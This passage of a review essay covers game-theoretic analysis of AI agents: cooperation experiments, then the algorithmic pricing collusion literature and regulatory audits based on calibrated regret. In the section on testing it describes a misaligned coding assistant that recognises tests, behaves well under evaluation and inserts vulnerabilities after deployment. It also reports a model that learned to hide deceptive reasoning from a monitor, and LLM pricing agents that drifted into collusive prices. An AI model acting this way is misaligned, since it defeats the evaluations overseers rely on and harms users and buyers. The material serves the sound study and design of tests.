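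Existing evidence is hard to reconcile with the theory. Teo's own review includes a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people, although the classical prediction is zero. Models also play differently when a game is presented as a story rather than as bare payoffs, while the classical prediction is the same for both. The theory may work better for abstract games whose textbook solutions a model recognises.

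*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* trains classifiers on standard strategies for repeated games, such as tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last move), and uses them to label how language models play. These labels are easy to understand, but a log may not contain the moves that distinguish one strategy from another. Against an opponent that always cooperates, tit-for-tat looks the same as unconditional cooperation and as grim trigger, which cooperates until the opponent defects and then defects forever. The three would respond differently to a new opponent that defects.

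Cuhel and colleagues used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 calibration scenarios to predict its behaviour in others. The average R² was 0.51, and the best was 0.70. An R² of 0 means a forecast is no better than always guessing the average, while 1 means it is perfect. The typical error is about 30% smaller than when guessing the average at an R² of 0.51, and about 45% smaller at 0.70. If a model's cooperation rate typically differed from its average by 30 points, a forecast with an R² of 0.51 would still typically be off by 21 points.

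This is probably more useful to a developer than a theoretical prediction that ignores how the particular model behaves. It doesn't show that the method predicts better than equilibrium analysis, because that comparison would require equilibrium predictions for the same scenarios. It also doesn't certify the agents' behaviour, since an average error reveals little about the rare scenario in which an agent does something harmful.

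### When the test is part of the game

A laboratory result supports a claim about deployment only if the agents would behave similarly in both settings. The effects of some differences are easy to measure. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models instead of copies, the rate of socially best choices fell by 6 points on average, mostly at the expense of the more cooperative models. A more basic problem is that the tested models may be withdrawn, as two of their 15 had been by the time they repeated the tests. Laboratory results are also weaker evidence about deployment if an agent knows that it is being tested and cares about the result.

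*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with a simple game. A company runs 1,000 tests on an AI coding assistant and then uses it 10,000 times. The assistant has a 50% chance of being misaligned, meaning that its goal is to insert security vulnerabilities. The company can recognise every vulnerability during testing and cancels deployment if it finds any.

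Suppose first that a misaligned assistant inserts vulnerabilities 1% of the time, whether or not anyone is testing it. Its chance of passing all 1,000 tests is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a perfect result would be strong evidence that the assistant is safe.

Now suppose the assistant chooses how often to misbehave and cares only about inserting vulnerabilities after deployment. If it can always recognise a test, it behaves perfectly during testing and misbehaves afterwards. Aligned and misaligned assistants both pass, so the company cannot tell from the tests which one it has.

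If tests and deployment look identical, the assistant has to use the same probability of misbehaving, p, in both. It gains from a higher p only if it passes every test, so it maximises

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × p.

The best choice is p = 1/1,001. A misaligned assistant then has a 37% chance of passing and inserts about 10 vulnerabilities in deployment. Passing lowers the probability that the assistant is misaligned from 50% to about 27%, much weaker evidence than the first calculation suggested. But the tests still catch most misaligned assistants and limit the damage from those that pass.

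This is another case of correlated copies. One copy of the assistant takes the tests, another works in deployment, and both make the same choices. The tests are therefore informative about the deployed copy, but an analyst would miss this by assuming that the deployed copy could change its behaviour while the tested copy kept behaving well.

Partial recognition may be the most realistic case, and it can be surprisingly harmful. Suppose that one deployment input in 500 contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, and the other deployment inputs look just like tests. A misaligned assistant that misbehaves only when it sees the sign passes every test and inserts about 20 vulnerabilities, twice as many as an assistant that passes without being able to recognise deployment. In this example, waiting for the sign is the best strategy if it appears in more than about 1 in 1,000 deployment inputs.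 Running more tests makes no difference, because the assistant never misbehaves without the sign.

The opposite problem, where some tests are obvious but real inputs never are, is less serious. A misaligned assistant behaves well in the obvious tests and misbehaves whenever it is unsure whether it is being tested, so adding realistic tests improves the chance of catching it. Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant that can do harm in ways the company doesn't recognise. Such an assistant can pass any number of tests by doing harm only in those ways.

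They draw several lessons for the design of tests:

- Make tests resemble deployment, or restrict deployment inputs so that they resemble the tests.
- Keep test material out of training data and other sources the model can access.
- Measure how well the model can distinguish tests from real use.
- State the argument for safety formally, including what the model can observe and what harm the evaluator can detect.
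- Consider AI designs that are easier to evaluate, for example ones whose possible actions a developer can limit through formal verification.

Making tests resemble deployment is especially difficult when agents interact with other agents. A scripted opponent in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma is very different from a real supplier with a trading history, its own software and money at stake. Even a realistic simulation may omit some detail that appears only in deployment. Restricting what agents can observe and do on a platform could make the two settings more alike, but it would also make the agents less useful.

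Cobben and colleagues found little sign that awareness of testing distorted their results. They used another language model to check the reasoning of ten models for evidence that a model had recognised the test and changed its behaviour to pass. They found such evidence in 0.34% of cases on average and in no more than 2% for any model. But the check can detect only what a model writes down. Kovařík and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and it learned to hide the reasoning while continuing the behaviour.

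## Pricing algorithms in markets and audits of their records

Laboratory games do not show whether agents behave the same way when real money is at stake. Pricing is a good area to study this, because programs already set petrol prices and rents for flats, and there are records of the prices and sales.

### Two equilibrium predictions for one market

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) uses a simple market with two sellers. In each round, a buyer arrives who values each seller's good at an amount between 0 and 1, all equally likely. The buyer chooses the good whose value to them most exceeds its price, or neither if both prices are higher than the goods are worth to them. Seller 1 supplies its good at a cost of 0.10, and seller 2 at a cost of 0.20.

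If the sellers meet only once, their equilibrium prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Economists treat these as the competitive benchmark because each price is the most profitable response to the other, even though both are far above cost. If the sellers instead charge 0.60 and 0.65, seller 1's expected profit rises from 0.159 to 0.169, and seller 2's rises from 0.114 to 0.122. Prices above the benchmark are called *supracompetitive*.

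The higher prices are not an equilibrium of a single round, because seller 2 could earn almost 0.130 by cutting its price to about 0.56. But neither seller could gain more than 0.008 by undercutting, so an analyst who certified only that the sellers were within 0.01 of equilibrium could not tell the competitive prices from the high ones.

When the game is repeated, the high prices can be an exact equilibrium. Suppose each seller charges the high price until someone undercuts, and both then return to the competitive prices forever. By undercutting, seller 2 gains about 0.0075 once and loses about 0.008 in every later round. The threat deters both sellers if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before. This condition is easy to satisfy when sellers change prices every day. Charging the competitive prices in every round is also an equilibrium, and so are many patterns in between.

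High prices therefore don't refute equilibrium analysis. The one-round game gives a precise prediction, but sellers may have good reason to depart from it. The repeated game has equilibria at so many prices that it predicts very little. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms keep prices high in this way without any agreement.

### Sellers that learn in simulations

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let sellers set prices by Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a running estimate of what each action will eventually earn. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Each program was instructed only to maximise its own profit, and the programs could not communicate. They consistently learned to charge prices above the competitive level, even when the sellers had different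 costs or faced different demand. They also learned to punish price cuts with a period of low prices, after which prices gradually rose again, much as the theory of repeated games would suggest.

Other researchers doubt that this is collusion. Hartline and colleagues cite Arnoud den Boer and colleagues, who examined the algorithm in detail and concluded that the simulations do not give enough evidence that Q-learning systematically learns collusive strategies. They also cite Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, who showed that prices can look collusive because the programs explore poorly. A program that experiments too little may never learn that a lower price would earn more.

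Simulations in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) support the doubters. Q-learning sellers competed in the two-seller market above in 100 runs of a million rounds each. The sellers had 19 possible prices and kept a single estimate for each, with no memory of what the rival had charged, so they could not make their prices depend on a rival's price cut. In most runs they still ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65. Hartline and colleagues attribute this to errors in the sellers' estimates.

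Buyers pay the same whether high prices come from threats or from mistakes, but a forecaster needs to know the cause. If a seller switches to a better algorithm, prices that depend on a mistake should fall, because the new algorithm will find that undercutting is profitable, while prices that depend on a credible threat may stay high.

Language models can reach high prices without this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4, now an old model, set prices in a two-seller market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes their design. They first tested candidate models as monopolists, because little can be learned about competition from a model that cannot price well without a competitor. They then had two agents compete, each with access to both sellers' past prices and its own sales and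 profits, and compared prices in the last 50 rounds with the competitive and monopoly levels.

One prompt told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. Another encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below the competitor can increase sales. Prices were above the competitive level, by an amount that depended substantially on such differences in wording. Fish and colleagues also found that concern about price wars contributed to the high prices. An owner could therefore get collusive prices from a prompt that doesn't ask for them.

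High prices also depend on who else is in the market. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model agents raised prices when their instructions gave future profits a lot of weight, and otherwise priced competitively. Prices rose by 22% with two of these patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and only 3% with five. In theory, collusion gets harder as sellers are added, which fits the decline after three agents but not the rise from two to three. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices stayed near the competitive level for all 1,000 rounds. A test that uses copies of one agent may therefore greatly overstate how much prices would rise in a mixed market.

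In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) studied firms that choose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. The market price depends on total production. GPT-4 found its equilibrium strategy in all three runs against a program that always played the equilibrium, and in all three against one that responded optimally to the previous round.

Two GPT-4 agents playing each other did not settle at the equilibrium. In nine runs of 300 rounds, they sometimes produced only half the equilibrium amount. Average prices ranged from 10% to over 80% above the equilibrium price, and individual prices were sometimes more than twice the equilibrium price. (The abstract's "200% above" would mean three times the equilibrium price, which the results do not support.) In a market with five firms of different sizes, average prices were 12% to 32% above equilibrium.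 The smallest firm took advantage of this by producing more than its equilibrium amount, and its profit was more than twice the equilibrium level.

Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the agents colluded deliberately. The agents invested almost optimally, and if they had switched to best responses at any point, they would have reached equilibrium within a few rounds. This shows that they could have reached equilibrium but doesn't explain why they didn't. A better test would force one agent to increase production and record whether the other retaliates.

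Cutting production is also unusually profitable in this market, because buyers spend the same total amount at any price under the demand curve Deshpande and Jacobson chose. If both firms in the two-firm market halve their production, each one's profit rises from 20% to 32.5% of total revenue, and further cuts would raise it more. There is no finite monopoly price to limit the increase, so the percentages may not carry over to ordinary markets.

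### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. According to Hartline and colleagues, its main finding was that prices rose substantially after both stations in a two-station market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing.

This is stronger evidence about deployment than a simulation, since the customers and the money were real, but it does not establish why prices rose. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have made the kind of mistake that Abada and Lambin describe. Better software could also detect that drivers care less about small price differences than managers had thought, which would raise the competitive price itself. The researchers had no public list of the stations that used algorithms, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set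 prices.

Comparable evidence on language-model agents does not seem to exist yet. The experiments above all used artificial markets, and the agents' owners had nothing to lose.

### Defining non-collusion without reading minds

A regulator could inspect a pricing program's source code, but the code of a neural network reveals little about its behaviour. The regulator could also test the program on simulated inputs, but the program may behave differently in tests, as described in the previous section. Hartline and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's emissions scandal. They propose auditing the records that a seller's program collects while it sets real prices.

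The audit checks whether the seller could have earned more by replacing each of its prices with another, given what its rivals actually charged. The measure, *calibrated regret*, is the swap regret from the first section with profit as the payoff. A seller that sells x units at price p, with a cost of c per unit, makes a profit of (p − c)x. Under this definition, a seller is non-collusive if its calibrated regret approaches zero as the record gets longer.

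The regret calculation holds rivals' prices fixed. A seller that avoids undercutting only because it fears a price war has positive regret, because undercutting would have raised its profit in that round. Hartline and colleagues deliberately treat an equilibrium as collusive if it depends on the threat of a price war. If every seller's regret approaches zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, which cannot depend on such threats.

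Sellers may still change their prices together. Hotels in a business district can all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each has low regret if its weekday price is the best reply to weekday conditions.

### A ten-round record worked by hand

Suppose a seller may charge €3, €5 or €6, and ten potential customers arrive each day. The record covers five busy days and five quiet ones. The table gives the price the seller charged and how much it would have sold at each price, with its rivals' prices unchanged.

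| Days | Price charged | Sales at €3 | Sales at €5 | Sales at €6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five busy days | €6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Five quiet days | €3 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the true cost is €1 per unit. The seller earned (6 − 1) × 4 = €20 on each busy day and (3 − 1) × 6 = €12 on each quiet day, or €160 in all. Charging €3 or €5 every day would have earned €140, and charging €6 every day would have earned €100. The seller earned more than it would have at any fixed price, so its ordinary regret is −€2 per day.

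To calculate calibrated regret, we consider each price the seller charged separately. On the days when it charged €6, a price of €5 would have earned (5 − 1) × 6 = €24 a day, which is €4 more than it earned. On the days when it charged €3, no other price would have done better. The calibrated regret is therefore €20 over ten days, or €2 per day. The seller's good pricing on quiet days hid its failure to compete on busy ones, which shows up only in calibrated regret. Hartline and colleagues have a similar example in which a seller can recognise buyers who place a low value on both goods.

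The regulator may not know that the cost is €1. At cost c, replacing €6 with €5 gains 6 − 2c on each busy day, so a seller with a cost of €3 would have had no reason to cut its price. But that seller would have made nothing on the quiet days, when any seller with a cost above €2.60 should have charged more than €3. No cost therefore explains the prices on both kinds of day. Regret is lowest at a cost of €2.60, where it is €0.40 per day.

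Hartline and colleagues call this minimum the *plausible* regret. The regulator calculates it using whichever cost, within the range it considers possible, is most favourable to the seller. If the regulator knew the cost was no more than €2, the plausible regret would be €1 per day. If the record contained only the busy days and any cost were possible, a cost of €3 would clear the seller completely. Variation in prices therefore helps an auditor, because the same cost has to explain all of them.

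### How much data the audit needs

A real record contains sales only at the prices the seller charged. The auditor uses the seller's randomisation to estimate sales at other prices, so the record must include the probability of each price in each round. Suppose that on busy days the seller charges €5 with probability 0.1 and €6 otherwise, and sells six units whenever it charges €5. For sales at €5, the auditor enters 6/0.1 = 60 on the busy days when the seller charges €5 and 0 on the busy days when it charges €6. On average, the entries equal the correct figure of 6, but individual entries are very noisy.

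The auditor therefore adds a margin of error to the estimated plausible regret, and the seller passes if the total is at most twice a chosen threshold r. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability at least 1 − α, and one whose plausible regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability. For k possible prices with a maximum of P, each charged with probability at least π in every round, the stated number of rounds is

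2 ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

With five prices up to 1, r = 0.05, α = 0.05 and π = 0.01, this is about 1.4 billion rounds. The proof in the 2025 paper needs a margin half as large as this formula gives, which takes four times as many rounds. A seller that changed its price every second would need almost 180 years to complete that many.

Honest sellers also have to experiment. Any algorithm that still works when random rounds are skipped can comply by choosing a price at random with probability kπ, which is 5% here. This adds at most 0.05 to its regret and about 5% to the length of the record. But r is also 0.05 in this example, so the seller's original algorithm would need almost no regret to be sure of passing. Experimenting a tenth as often lowers the maximum added regret to 0.005 but makes the record almost 100 times longer. Hartline and colleagues call the burden minimal, which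 is fair in the long run but not at these numbers. They acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the audit suits online markets with very frequent sales.

### Pessimistic regret for prices nobody tried

The original audit fails any seller that never tries some of its possible prices. The 2025 version doesn't require sellers to try every price. It assumes that raising a price never increases sales, and assigns each untried price the highest sales consistent with that assumption and the record. The regret calculated from these figures is the *pessimistic* calibrated regret.

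Suppose an honest seller with a cost of €1 per unit charges €5 on a busy day, sells six units and earns €24. The auditor assumes that a price of €3 would have sold to all ten customers. That would have earned only €20, so the seller never has to try it. The auditor also assumes that all six buyers would have stayed at a price of €6, which would have earned €30. The seller therefore appears to have €6 of regret, although the higher price would really have sold four units and earned €20. The seller can show this by occasionally charging €6. In general, a seller needs evidence about higher prices, because the auditor's pessimistic assumption always makes an untried increase look profitable.

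Hartline and colleagues prove that this audit is at least as permissive as any other audit that reliably fails sellers whose regret doesn't vanish. They also show that an auditor can estimate the price probabilities from the prices alone if the seller's algorithm changes them slowly enough.

### Steering a seller that has no ordinary regret

Many learning algorithms guarantee only low ordinary regret. That guarantee was too weak in the ten-round record because the seller knew which days were busy. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that it is too weak even when no seller has private information.

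In the paper's example, the two sellers have no costs, and each charges 1, 2 or 3. The table gives rounded values for their expected profits per round, with seller 1's first.

| | Seller 2 charges 1 | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 1 | 0.615, 0.385 | 0.850, 0.300 | 0.872, 0.385 |
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 0.770, 0.615 | 1.230, 0.770 | 1.700, 0.450 |
| Seller 1 charges 3 | 0.615, 0.795 | 1.155, 1.230 | 1.845, 1.155 |

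In the most profitable correlated equilibrium, both sellers charge 2. Seller 2 uses a common kind of algorithm that nearly always picks the price that would have earned the most in total so far. Multiplicative weights, from the section on learning, behaves this way.

Seller 1 takes advantage of this by first charging 1 for 1,000 rounds. Seller 2 responds by charging 1, which would have earned it 385 by the end, compared with 300 for a price of 2 and slightly less than 385 for a price of 3.

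Seller 1 then charges 3 for 1,100 rounds. Seller 2's best reply is now 2, which earns 1.230 a round, while 3 earns 1.155. But the price of 2 starts 85 behind the price of 3 in total earnings and catches up by only 0.075 a round, so it would need about 1,133 rounds to overtake. Seller 2 therefore soon switches to 3 and stays there until the end.

If we ignore the short changeover, seller 1 earns 2,644.5 instead of the 2,583 it would have earned at equilibrium, and seller 2 earns 1,655.5 instead of 1,617. Neither seller has ordinary regret, because no fixed price would have earned it more. But both have calibrated regret, because seller 1 would have earned an average of 0.074 more per round by charging 2 whenever it charged 1, and seller 2 would have earned an average of 0.039 more by charging 2 whenever it charged 3.

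Buyers lose little in this example because the early discounts nearly offset the later increase, so the average price rises only from 2 to 2.05. But the example proves that two sellers can pass an audit of ordinary regret while both earning more than they would in any correlated equilibrium.

### What a pass certifies

A pass certifies that the seller's prices were close to the best replies to market conditions for some cost in the regulator's range, which may not include the seller's real cost. In the Q-learning simulations, seller 1's true cost was 0.10, and its estimated regret at that cost was about 0.012. At an assumed cost of 0.30, the estimate fell to 0.003. With a cutoff of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator thought 0.30 was possible. The pricing program had the correct cost, but the prices it found would have been competitive for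 a seller with a higher one.

In these simulations, Hartline and colleagues compared the estimated regret with the cutoff without adding the margin of error. With 19 prices and 1% exploration, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, in a market where a seller can earn at most 1 per round, so no seller could have passed the full test. The simulations show how the assumed cost affects the estimate, but not that the audit would work on a record of this length.

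Passing the audit also clears only one seller. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can be above the competitive level even when one of two sellers has vanishing calibrated regret and neither uses threats. That seller responds well to a rival whose price is too high. Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the rival would fail the audit, because two sellers with vanishing calibrated regret cannot both keep charging prices above the competitive level. So the regulator would need every seller to pass at its true cost to certify that a market's prices are competitive.

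Regulating the largest sellers may be enough to lower prices substantially. In an experiment with five firms, Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest, which together held 60% of the market, with programs that always played a best response. The other firms' GPT-4 agents then competed more, and prices fell almost to the equilibrium level. They ran this experiment only three times, and their programs knew the demand curve exactly.

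The certificate applies to a record, not to the algorithm that produced it. Hartline, Wang and Zhang imagine a seller that secretly flips a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive algorithm, the seller passes, and they prove that no audit of the record could detect that the seller might have run the collusive one. A seller could therefore pass this year and collude next year without changing its software.

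Failing the audit does not prove collusion either, since a badly designed algorithm also has regret. Hartline and colleagues reply that a profit-seeking seller has no good reason to use a bad algorithm when better ones are available. But a seller may charge less than the most profitable price today to win customers for next month, and the audit would count this as regret. The audit also assumes that a seller's cost never changes, so in its present form it does not fit retail petrol, the market with the best-known field evidence, where wholesale prices move every day.

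### A rule against failing the audit

American courts have generally required an explicit agreement before they punish firms for collusion, so tacit collusion alone is legal. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords shared confidential information through its algorithm. This theory would not cover two programs that learn to keep prices high without exchanging information.

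Hartline and colleagues present their audit as a possible *per se* rule, which makes a practice illegal without any investigation of its effects. A seller would break the law by using an algorithm that fails the audit. The researchers consider this fair because good algorithms can pass, and less restrictive than San Francisco's ban on automated rent-setting, which also excludes software that lowers rents. Where costs are uncertain, they would also have a court decide which costs are believable under the *rule of reason*, by examining the circumstances of the case. Platforms that supply pricing software could also log the costs that sellers enter.

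The proposal would give courts a new kind of evidence, but it would also restrict how firms set prices. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices "without regard to the likely reactions of its competitors". The audit would impose much the same requirement, because it compares each price with its alternatives while keeping rivals' prices fixed. An algorithm that correctly predicts a price war and avoids it can fail the audit, even though it maximises its owner's long-run profit. Hartline and colleagues regard such algorithms as a problem for competition, but legislators would have to decide whether to prohibit pricing that anticipates rivals' reactions.
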